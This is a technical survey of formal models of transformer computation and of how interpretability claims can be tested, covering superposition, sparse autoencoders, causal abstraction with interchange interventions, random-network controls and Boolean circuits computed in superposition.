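# Formal Models of Transformer Computation and What They Make Testable in Interpretability

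## Transformers, features and the five kinds of formal model

A transformer is a neural network that maps a sequence of symbols to a prediction, usually of the next symbol. Almost all large language models are transformers. Engineers choose the architecture and the training method, and training sets the weights, but nobody specifies the procedure that the trained network carries out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

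A formal model replaces the transformer with a simpler mathematical object, such as a network of logic gates or a short program, that people can prove theorems about. The idea predates the transformer. Barez and colleagues recount that Minsky and Papert worked out in 1969 which predicates particular neural architectures could represent, and that researchers in the 1990s extracted finite automata from recurrent networks. Five kinds of model matter for transformers today: Boolean circuits, RASP programs, threshold circuits, tensor networks and continuous dynamical systems. Each keeps only part of what the real network does, so this section describes the real network first.

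### What a transformer computes

The input is a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding step gives each token a vector of d numbers, the sum of one vector for the token wᵢ and one for its position i:

xᵢ = E(wᵢ) + P(i)

From here on the network carries one vector per position, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its result back in. Because the stream is a sum, an early layer can affect a much later one directly. Multiplying the early layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix shows how strongly the two connect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) builds on this picture by counting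 two components as connected when the subspace one writes to aligns far more closely than expected by chance with the subspace the other reads from.

Attention comes first in each layer, and it moves information between positions. An attention head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the vectors in the stream it computes queries qᵢ = Qxᵢ, keys kⱼ = Kxⱼ and values vⱼ = Vxⱼ, and then

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √dₖ

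αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

head(x)ᵢ = O Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

where dₖ is the length of a key. The second line is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The third line is therefore a weighted average of the values, followed by a matrix. In models that generate text, position i averages only over itself and earlier positions. Q and K settle where a head looks, V and O what it carries away.

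An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows, and it works on each position separately. With several heads h, the whole layer is

yᵢ = xᵢ + Σₕ headₕ(x)ᵢ

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + W₂ ReLU(W₁yᵢ + b₁) + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each coordinate it acts on is a neuron of the MLP. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) present the layer in this form in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*.

Their equations omit one component, layer normalization. It subtracts from a vector the mean μ of its own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β to each coordinate:

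LN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here σ² is the variance of the coordinates, ε is a small constant and ⊙ is coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. Current models normally apply this normalization to the vector just before it enters attention or the MLP. Theorists often omit normalization for convenience, although Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that it can drastically change what a transformer can express. A theorem proved without it needs further argument before it applies to a real model.

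At the end, an output matrix turns each final vector into one score per vocabulary token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For yes-or-no questions, theorists instead use a single output row w and take the answer to be yes when w · xₙ is positive. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a transformer's weights, calls this choice extremely common.

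### Counting letters with one attention head

In the string "a a b a b", the a's outnumber the b's three to two, and a transformer with a single attention head can detect this.

Give the residual stream four coordinates. The letter a gets the embedding (1, 0, 0, 0) and b gets (0, 1, 0, 0). Position embeddings are zero, so the last two coordinates start empty. Now set Q and K to zero. Every score is then 0, and since exp(0) = 1, softmax gives each of the five positions a weight of 1/5. Let V copy out the first two coordinates. At the last position the head computes

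⅕ [(1, 0) + (1, 0) + (0, 1) + (1, 0) + (0, 1)] = (3/5, 2/5)

and O writes this pair into the two empty coordinates. The final vector is (0, 1, 3/5, 2/5). With the MLP's weights at zero and the output row w = (0, 0, 1, −1), the result is 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. The sign is positive, so the answer is yes.

The empty coordinates are necessary. If the head had added its averages to the coordinates that already held the last letter, the sums would have been 3/5 and 7/5, and their difference, −4/5, would have given the wrong answer. According to Yang and colleagues, each layer of a hand-built transformer typically writes only to coordinates that are still zero. The network then resembles a program that sets each variable once.

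The same weights work for any length. With A a's and B b's among n letters, the output is (A − B)/n, which always has the right sign. The margin shrinks as the string grows, so a lead of one letter gives 1/5 in a string of five and 1/1001 in a string of 1,001. Layer normalization with γ = 1 and β = 0 doesn't change the sign, because it subtracts the same mean from both coordinates and divides both by the same positive number. It can also enlarge a small margin. Yang and colleagues describe a construction that clips every coordinate to a tiny +δ or −δ and then uses layer normalization to scale these to +1 and −1.

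Training can also produce equal attention weights, but in a different way. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) reports an experiment with a one-layer, one-head transformer, eight dimensions wide, trained to name the most frequent token type in a sequence. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, which leaves every key at right angles to the vector (1, 1, …, 1). The model learned queries parallel to that vector, so every dot product was zero. The attention weights therefore match those of the hand-built head, although someone who inspected only Q and K would have seen no zeros there.

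### Features, directions and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally and uses in later computation. In the counting example, the share of a's is a feature because the third coordinate holds it and the output row uses it. Researchers have not settled on a definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. "Any function of the input" is far too broad, and "any property humans understand" excludes properties a network might discover before people do. They preferred "any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron", and admitted that this is slightly circular.

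Most work assumes that features are linear directions. On this view, a vector x in the stream is approximately a sum

x ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_N w_N

in which fᵢ is the strength of feature i and wᵢ its direction. Only this last step is linear. The strengths themselves can be very complicated functions of the text. If the directions are at right angles and have length 1, then the dot product x · wᵢ returns fᵢ exactly, and a neuron in the next layer can pick out the feature in one step.

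The residual stream has limited room, however. Elhage and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that an MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions. If the network represents more features than the stream has dimensions, the feature directions cannot all be at right angles to each other.

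A two-dimensional example shows why. Let w₁ = (1, 0). A direction at right angles to w₁ must be (0, 1) or (0, −1), up to length, so let w₂ = (0, 1). A third direction (p, q) needs p = 0 to be at right angles to w₁ and q = 0 to be at right angles to w₂, which leaves only the zero vector, and that has no direction. So among any three features in a plane, at least two must overlap. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, using directions that overlap. In large models, these directions are nearly orthogonal. Interference is the error that other active features add when one feature is read out.

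The most even arrangement in the plane sets the three directions 120° apart, so that any two have a dot product of −1/2. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it as a worked example, with a ReLU to clean up the readout. If every active feature has strength 1, the results are these:

| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with w₁, w₂, w₃ | After ReLU |
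|---|---|---|---|
| first only | w₁ | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | w₁ + w₂ | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly, while two active features are each recovered at half strength. When all three are active, the vector is the same as when none are, so no decoder can distinguish those two cases. No other choice of three unit directions in the plane has less total overlap, measured as the sum of squared dot products over ordered pairs of distinct directions. For N unit directions in d dimensions, this sum is at least N(N − d)/d. The bound here is 3/2, and these directions meet it because each of the six ordered pairs contributes 1/4.

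So superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training small networks to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. The number of nearly orthogonal directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its dimension, so larger spaces have room for many more features. These results concern only storing features, and computing new features from overlapping ones is harder and has its own limits.

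Superposition would also explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features by 45° makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the features' directions stay perpendicular.

To look for unknown features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations h collected from one place in the network. An SAE is a small network of its own:

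z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training makes the reconstruction ĥ close to h while penalizing or limiting the number of nonzero entries in z. The vector z has many more entries than h, so D acts as a large dictionary of directions, and each input uses only a few of them. Researchers call the entries of z latents, and a latent is only a candidate for a feature. The SAE's designer chooses the number of latents. One SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were ever active, and neither number is a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations, so good scores are limited evidence that an SAE has found the model's features.

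### Two meanings of "circuit"

Interpretability researchers and complexity theorists both study "circuits" in transformers, and they mean different things.

Interpretability researchers use "circuit" to mean a part of a particular trained network. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) represent the network as a graph G = (V, E) of components and connections, and a circuit as a subgraph that carries out a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists attention heads and MLP blocks as the usual nodes, and single neurons or SAE features as more recent choices. An edge can skip layers because the residual stream connects every component to all later ones.

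A circuit in complexity theory is a network of logic gates. Kolaitis and Sengupta define it as a graph without cycles whose nodes are input bits and gates for AND, OR, NOT and sometimes majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem about strings of every length needs a family of circuits, one per length. Theorists study how the number of gates and the depth grow with the length.

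The counting example has a circuit in both senses. The interpretability circuit runs from the embedding through one head to the output and leaves out the MLP. The gate circuit for five letters, with 1 for a and 0 for b, is a single majority gate. AND and OR gates can compute the same function by checking each of the ten possible triples of positions for three a's, but the number of combinations to check grows rapidly as strings get longer. Neither circuit can be deduced from the other, because tracing a subgraph does not reveal which logical function its parts compute, and a gate circuit contains no information about which head performs the computation.

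### Five formal models

In the Boolean circuit model, each feature is a bit, and the network computes ANDs, ORs and NOTs of these bits. Yang and colleagues show that one MLP can compute any Boolean function of m bits exactly, using 2ᵐ neurons in their simplest construction. The model has no direct representation of magnitude, so a quantity such as 3/5 can appear only as a string of bits.

RASP is a family of programming languages that began with Weiss and colleagues in 2021. Its basic object is a program variable that holds one value per position. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a dialect with three main operations. "Select" scores pairs of positions, "aggregate" averages a variable using those scores, and an element-wise operation corresponds to the MLP. One program covers every input length, whereas Huang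 and colleagues observe that the circuits interpretability researchers trace usually belong to particular lengths and templates. RASP does not describe feature geometry, the directions, angles and shapes in which a network arranges its features in activation space.

Each gate in a threshold circuit adds up its inputs with fixed weights and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set threshold. A single gate with weight +1 for every a, −1 for every b and a threshold of 1 can therefore compute whether a string has more a's than b's. Theorists use these circuits mainly to prove what a transformer of fixed depth cannot do. Such proofs don't show which of the permitted computations a transformer will learn in training.

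Tensor networks describe a layer as a polynomial whose coefficients form a large array that factors into smaller ones. Part of a transformer already has this form. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* shows that an attention head with fixed attention weights is a linear map, with one matrix mixing positions and another acting on each vector. Softmax, ReLU and layer normalization are not polynomials, so a tensor network model has to freeze, approximate or replace them.

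The last model treats the vectors as moving points. Each layer adds a displacement to the stream, so a stack of layers looks like a sequence of small steps along a path, which a differential equation can describe. In the counting example, the vector for the final letter moves from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 3/5, 2/5) in a single jump. The continuous model leaves out such jumps. Real transformers have few layers, each with its own weights, and their steps need not be small.

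## What makes an interpretability claim testable

Suppose a researcher inspects the counting transformer and reports that its attention head "computes the share of each letter". No measurement could count against this report yet, because its author has not committed to any. To make it testable, the researcher has to fix five things:

- a formal model, here a program with two variables, the share of a's and the share of b's, and a last step that compares them;
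- a map from activations to the model's variables, here the third coordinate of the final vector for the a's and the fourth for the b's;
- a domain of inputs, such as all strings of a's and b's up to 1,000 letters;
- an error tolerance, such as how far the third coordinate may stray from the true share;
- a null comparison, meaning the score that the same test gives on a network without the mechanism, for instance one with random weights.

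*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the domain of inputs determines whether two interpretations can be distinguished. A translation model learns from text in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One of its neurons fires for these people and makes the Spanish article masculine. The neuron could represent profession or gender, and no sentence from the training text can distinguish the two, though a sentence about a male nurse could. The difference matters because the model infers gender from profession only if the neuron represents profession.

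The error tolerance matters most when researchers interpret a substitute for the network. SAE latents are part of the SAE rather than the model, and the same is true of the latents in a transcoder, a sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from its input. Such a replacement is faithful if it computes nearly the same thing as the part it replaces. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) call a replacement δ-equivalent to the original on a set of activations if no coordinate of its output is off by more than δ anywhere in that set. For GPT-2, they found that the error grows in later layers, until they doubt that the features still mean much. They also found that paraphrasing the input can change which SAE and transcoder features are most active, although the underlying model also changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the smallest paraphrases.

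### Theorems and bridging assumptions

An experiment can't refute a theorem about a formal model, but it can refute a bridging assumption, the empirical claim that links the theorem to an actual network. For example, a line of algebra proves that the hand-built counting head gives the right answer at every length. Suppose the same head runs in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, on a string of 501 a's and 500 b's. The two shares are about 0.5005 and 0.4995, and the format rounds both to 0.5. The output is therefore 0 instead of 1/1001, and the network fails to detect that a's are the majority. The theorem assumes that the network computes with real numbers, and this assumption is false in bfloat16.

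Most theorems about transformers need several such assumptions, for instance that layer normalization makes no difference or that features are linear directions. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is false, but not which one. A researcher who favors a model can then blame an assumption that nobody had mentioned, so it helps to write the assumptions down before the experiment.

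What we can learn from a failed prediction also depends on what the formal model restricts. Threshold circuits restrict only which input-output functions a transformer can compute, so no measured angle between features can be evidence against them. A RASP program, whether handwritten or extracted from a network, restricts the algorithm by fixing the intermediate variables and how each depends on the others. Other models restrict feature geometry. If a model predicts three features 120° apart in a plane, a measured angle of 90° is evidence against it.

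In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) built 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10. All were at least 96% accurate, yet they used six different procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Researchers could not distinguish these procedures by accuracy alone, so they have to look inside the network and, preferably, change something there.

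### Interchange interventions, step by step

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. Roughly, the two must agree in their ordinary outputs and in how those outputs change when someone alters an intermediate value. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains the theory with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), and the task is to decide whether it is true that both pairs contain equal items or neither does. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if x₁ = x₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for x₃ and x₄, and the answer is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

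A small network can do this for inputs of 0 and 1. Its first layer has four neurons:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Write a for u₁ + u₂, which equals |x₁ − x₂|, and b for u₃ + u₄. The remaining layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

and the network's answer is 1 if y = 0, and 0 if y is positive. The proposed map reads B₁ from the first two neurons (B₁ = 1 if u₁ = u₂) and B₂ from the other two.

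An interchange intervention tests this map with two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on both, then run it on the base again, but overwrite u₁ and u₂ with their values from the source run and let the later layers finish. We do the same to the algorithm by overwriting B₁. If the map is right, the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

| Run | u₁, u₂, u₃, u₄ | y | Network's answer | B₁, B₂ | Algorithm's answer |
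|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| base (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| source (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| base, with u₁, u₂ and B₁ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

Both ordinary runs give 0 and the mixed run gives 1, so the intervention did not just copy the source's answer. The 16 possible inputs form 256 pairs of base and source, and the network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs on which they agree, which is 100% here.

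A wrong map, such as one in which u₁ alone carries B₁, can fail the test on a single base and source. With the same base and the source (0, 1, 0, 0), whose first pair is unmatched, u₁ is 0 on both inputs. Copying it therefore leaves the network's answer at 0, whereas the algorithm's answer becomes 1. The correct map also has limits if the inputs may be any real numbers. When the first pair differs by 1 and the second by 0.001, both pairs are unmatched, so the answer should be 1, but y is about 0.008 and the network's answer is 0.

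In general, the condition is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H the algorithm, i an intervention on the network, ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ the translation from network states to algorithm states. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation alone does not settle where in the network each variable sits. A constructive abstraction adds that by giving every variable its own separate group of neurons.

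In trained networks, separate groups of neurons rarely match an algorithm's variables. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, no groups of neurons matched B₁ and B₂, but the variables appeared after a rotation of a layer's activation space. Researchers therefore use an alignment map φ, an invertible function on the activation vector h. They compute φ(h) for the base and source inputs, replace some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and apply φ⁻¹ to convert the result back into an activation vector. Distributed alignment search, the usual method, uses gradient descent to adjust φ until the network's answers under intervention match the algorithm's.

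### How flexible may the map be?

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be a rotation, or even linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, so the test cannot distinguish one such algorithm from another. The proof makes mild assumptions: the set of inputs is countable, different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and at every layer some activation leads to each possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

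Since every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated φ can recover which inputs went into a swap. φ⁻¹ can then send the swapped vector to an activation that yields whatever answer the algorithm prescribes, because every answer is reachable from some activation. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only converts the activation it is given into the answer.

The premises are bridging assumptions, and Sutter and colleagues treat them as such. They prove that transformers with random real-valued weights almost surely map different inputs to different internal representations, and they acknowledge that some networks may be unable to produce certain outputs.

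Their experiments extended the theorem's result to networks that cannot do the task. On hierarchical equality, a flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% in a small MLP with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ann and Bob met at the bar. Bob gave the book to", where the right continuation is "Ann". The candidate algorithm had one inner variable, the order in which the names recur. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer nonlinear map gave nearly perfect IIA both before training and throughout it, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Because a network with random weights has no procedure for this task, the map must have supplied one.

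Linear maps may miss variables that a network stores nonlinearly, while unrestricted maps find any variable anywhere, and there is no principled way to choose a limit between the two. Two results from the same paper suggest ways to reduce this problem. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's real ability. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data.

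Geiger and colleagues base their reply on that kind of failure. They accept that, with unlimited maps, every network implements every algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives control over the output. But they want an explanation to predict what a system will do on inputs nobody has tried. If a child uses B₁ and B₂ to solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A map that fits only the examples used to find it doesn't support such predictions. On this view, linear maps have no special status, but there is some reason to trust them because they generalize. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which researchers used variables they had located with linear maps to help predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task.

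Restricting the map to linear functions does not remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with an extra neuron, g, that records the gender of a sentence's subject and whose output connects to nothing. A separate direction, n, controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, with positive values producing a plural. In (g, n) coordinates, "the man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5). Replacing only the man's coordinate along the diagonal between g and n with the woman's adds (1, 1) to the man's vector. The result is (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes plural. This makes it look as if the model derives the verb's number from the subject's gender, although nothing in the model reads g.

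They call this a parasite feature, because the map uses one direction to tell the inputs apart and shifts the activation along another that changes the output. The same thing happened in a test of a claim that researchers had taken seriously. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers almost without error, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. If so, replacing the variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Pure rotations had failed to find this variable, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates achieved high IIA. When Sutter and colleagues deleted those two dimensions, however, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, against 99.1% before. This is strong evidence that the model does its carrying elsewhere, though not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. High IIA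 is necessary to show that a model uses such a variable, but it isn't sufficient.

### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after that study, collects cases in which probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction all yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It adds a small example in which a simple classifier could partly read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of an untrained language model. Random weights still give different words different vectors, and the classifier can use those differences.

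The remedy is to run the whole analysis, including any search for a map, on networks that lack the mechanism, and to report how far the real network exceeds them. In the Pythia results, the linear map passes this control, but the eight-layer map fails because it scores as well before training as after. Besides using fully random networks, researchers can reset a single block to test whether the effect depends on what that block learned, or use a partly trained checkpoint to test whether the effect appears together with the ability. These controls often take little compute, since 20 random networks are enough to allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05.

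*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls such corrections a low bar. A random-network control may well miss a parasite feature, since the direction that shifts a sum by ten probably arises only through training. Deleting the dimensions is the better test for such a feature.

### Several explanations for one network

A control that shows an explanation beats chance doesn't rule out other explanations that do equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1.

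They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. On average, the neurons in each part could be read as logic gates in 536 ways consistent with their activations. They then took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that match the algorithms' variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. Most of these explanations contradict each other, even though they all concern the same behavior of the same nine or so neurons and pass the same tests.

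As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the count, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues note that these are toy networks and that language models may behave differently, but they would want to see this demonstrated. At least one real dispute of this type has occurred. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism. A third study found that both were partly correct and that their methods made them impossible to compare.

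Having several explanations that all work is a problem for someone who wants to know which algorithm the network runs, but not for someone who only wants to predict or steer the model. Preferring the simplest explanation is of limited help, because many of the rivals are equally simple. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends richer interventions when a network has redundant pathways, each sufficient for the behavior, and a narrower class of admissible explanations when several explanations merely fit the data equally well. Where rivals remain, researchers should report all of them instead of picking one.

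Sun and Toneva test whether two networks share an interpretation without having to name the algorithm either one uses. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. To compare two networks, they make variants of each by altering components that don't affect its behavior, then check whether a network's internal representations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. If they don't, the two networks probably share an interpretation. They score the similarity of the interpretations from 0 to 1. Among the permutation checkers, pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. On the task of completing "gave the book to", GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other, which fits earlier reports that the two families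 use different circuits.

The method has bridging assumptions too. It measures resemblance by how well a linear transformation turns one set of representations into another, so it may classify two networks as different even if they run the same algorithm, when their representations have very different geometry. Using it also requires knowing which components are safe to alter. For GPT-2 and Pythia, that knowledge came from published circuits, which may not be unique.

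Economists have long had to state the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want interpretability researchers to name their assumptions too, test at least one, and explain what changes if it is false. None of the ten well-known papers they read had a section devoted to such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, gave the same result but is weaker evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. One assumption they list for activation patching, a common name for interchange interventions on networks, is that the intervention does not activate a normally dormant pathway. The corresponding assumption in the carrying experiment is that Llama uses those two dimensions when it adds, and deleting them tested that assumption.

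## Boolean circuits computed in superposition

A layer that gives each Boolean gate its own neuron can compute no more gates than it has neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) shows how a layer can compute many more, provided that few features are on at once.

### Representations that a later layer can use

Let a(x) be the activation vector for input x, and let f(x) be a feature with value 0 or 1. The network represents f weakly if there is a vector r for which the dot product r · a(x) is larger for every input with f(x) = 1 than for any input with f(x) = 0. It represents f ε-linearly if there is a vector r for which r · a(x), plus a constant if needed, is within ε of f(x) for every input.

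Weak representation may leave no margin between inputs where a feature is on and inputs where it is off. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the inputs are points in a square with coordinates between −1 and 1. The feature f₁ is on when the first coordinate is positive, and f₂ is on when the second is. The points (0.001, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) are almost identical, but "f₁ AND f₂" is true only of the first. An MLP layer with finite weights maps nearly identical inputs to nearly identical outputs, so no linear readout of its output can stay close to 1 wherever the AND is true and close to 0 wherever it is false.

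Contrary to a stronger claim by Hänni and colleagues, an MLP layer can at least make the AND separable here. The function ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂, which is positive exactly when both are. But its value can be arbitrarily close to zero, so interference would obscure it in a layer that computes many features at once.

An ε-linear representation guarantees a margin. For two bits,

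x₁ AND x₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

because the sum exceeds 1 only when both bits are 1. Suppose the neuron receives readouts that are each off by at most ε, with ε below 1/2. Its output is then within 2ε of 1 when both features are on, and between 0 and 2ε otherwise. The AND is therefore 2ε-linearly represented, and the next layer can use it in the same way. In the worst case the error doubles with each layer, so an error of 0.02 grows to 0.64 after five layers. A deep network needs some way to remove it.

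### Universal AND

The universal AND task is to compute the AND of every pair among m features. With 1,000 features, a layer with one neuron per pair needs 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 neurons.

Hänni and colleagues instead share neurons between pairs of features. Each neuron connects with weight 1 to a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only if at least two of its features are on. To read the AND of features k and l, they average all the neurons that connect to both.

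For 1,000 features, take 10,000 neurons and let each connect to each feature with probability 1/10. Any pair then shares about 100 neurons, and any third feature connects to about 10 of those. If exactly three features are on, the average readouts are:

| Pair being read | Average readout | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| both features on | 1.1 | 1 |
| one on, one off | 0.2 | 0 |
| both off | 0.03 | 0 |

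The 0.2 arises because each of the two other active features switches on about 10 of the 100 shared neurons. It varies by only about 0.04 from pair to pair, so a cutoff at 1/2 gives the right answer for all 499,500 pairs on almost every such input, with a fiftieth of the neurons. The inputs must be sparse, because with ten features on, a pair with only one of its features on would average about 0.9, well over the cutoff.

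The general proof connects each feature to each of d neurons with probability log²m/√d. A pair of features then shares about log⁴m neurons, and a third feature connects to only about log⁶m/√d of these. For a fixed number of active features, the readout error is at most of order log⁴m/√d, so a width of order log⁸m/ε² keeps it below ε on every sparse input. This width grows more slowly than any power of m, but it is still large. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features. For 1,000 features it is about 97 million, roughly 200 times the number of feature pairs. The design works on typical inputs at that scale, but the proof gives no useful bound there.

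A layer with random Gaussian weights can also compute these ANDs, without any design. The readout for features k and l adds the activations of neurons whose weights to both features have the same sign and subtracts the rest. When both features are on, the same-sign neurons are more active on average because their weights reinforce each other. When either feature is off, the additions and subtractions cancel, apart from noise of order 1/√d. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may find ANDs that the network never uses. Training may not change the readouts much. In *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy model trained with its first layer frozen at random values developed a similar pattern of readouts.

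### Inputs in superposition and deep circuits

So far each feature has had its own input coordinate. In a residual stream, the features share d dimensions, so the layer can only estimate each feature's value from its direction. Each other active feature adds an error of about 1/√d to the estimate.

A neuron that connects to a random subset of features adds up all their errors. With about m/√d connected features and errors of random sign, the total is about √m/d^¾, which is small only if d is well above m^⅔. Dense random weights avoid this sum because they act directly on the activation vector, without estimating individual features. Their error stays near 1/√d even if m is a large fixed power of d. A width of about √m is therefore enough for one layer, as Hänni and colleagues' theorem states, although their abstract gives m^⅔ for the same task. Both widths are sufficient, but neither is a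 proven minimum.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the number of dimensions needed to store the inputs. It gives every AND its own threshold gate and assumes that k of m features are on and that feature directions are random. When log k is tiny compared with log m, the shared vector needs between 2k log m and 16k log m dimensions. The number depends partly on whether the threshold is optimized or set halfway between the sums for one and two active features, and on whether the expected number of wrong outputs must vanish or all outputs must be right with high probability. The expected count is the stricter criterion because gates share features, so one unlucky draw can make many of them wrong at once. For 20 active features out of a million, the paper's fuller formulas give a narrower range, from about 3,200 to 5,400 dimensions.

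Deep circuits are harder because each layer's output is the next layer's input. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate AND layers with error-correction layers, which work in three steps:

1. Estimate every feature from the current activation vector.
2. Give each feature a fixed random pattern of +1s and −1s on about √d neurons, and add up the patterns, each multiplied by its feature's estimate.
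3. Round each neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, using a staircase function built from ReLUs. One step of the staircase is 3 ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3 ReLU(x − 2/3), which is 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 upwards.

Rounding erases any error below 1/3. Each neuron belongs to about m/√d patterns, so the error it receives is again about √m/d^¾. With a million neurons and ten million features, each neuron adds up 10,000 errors of about 0.001, which typically come to 0.1, small enough for rounding to remove. The method fails when m approaches d^1.5, which is why a deep network needs about m^⅔ neurons per layer to compute a circuit of width m. After rounding, the main remaining errors come from overlaps between the patterns of active features. These are of order 1/√d and don't build up from layer to layer. The resulting network has twice the circuit's depth, and it works for all but a negligible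 fraction of the inputs that keep every layer of the circuit sparse.

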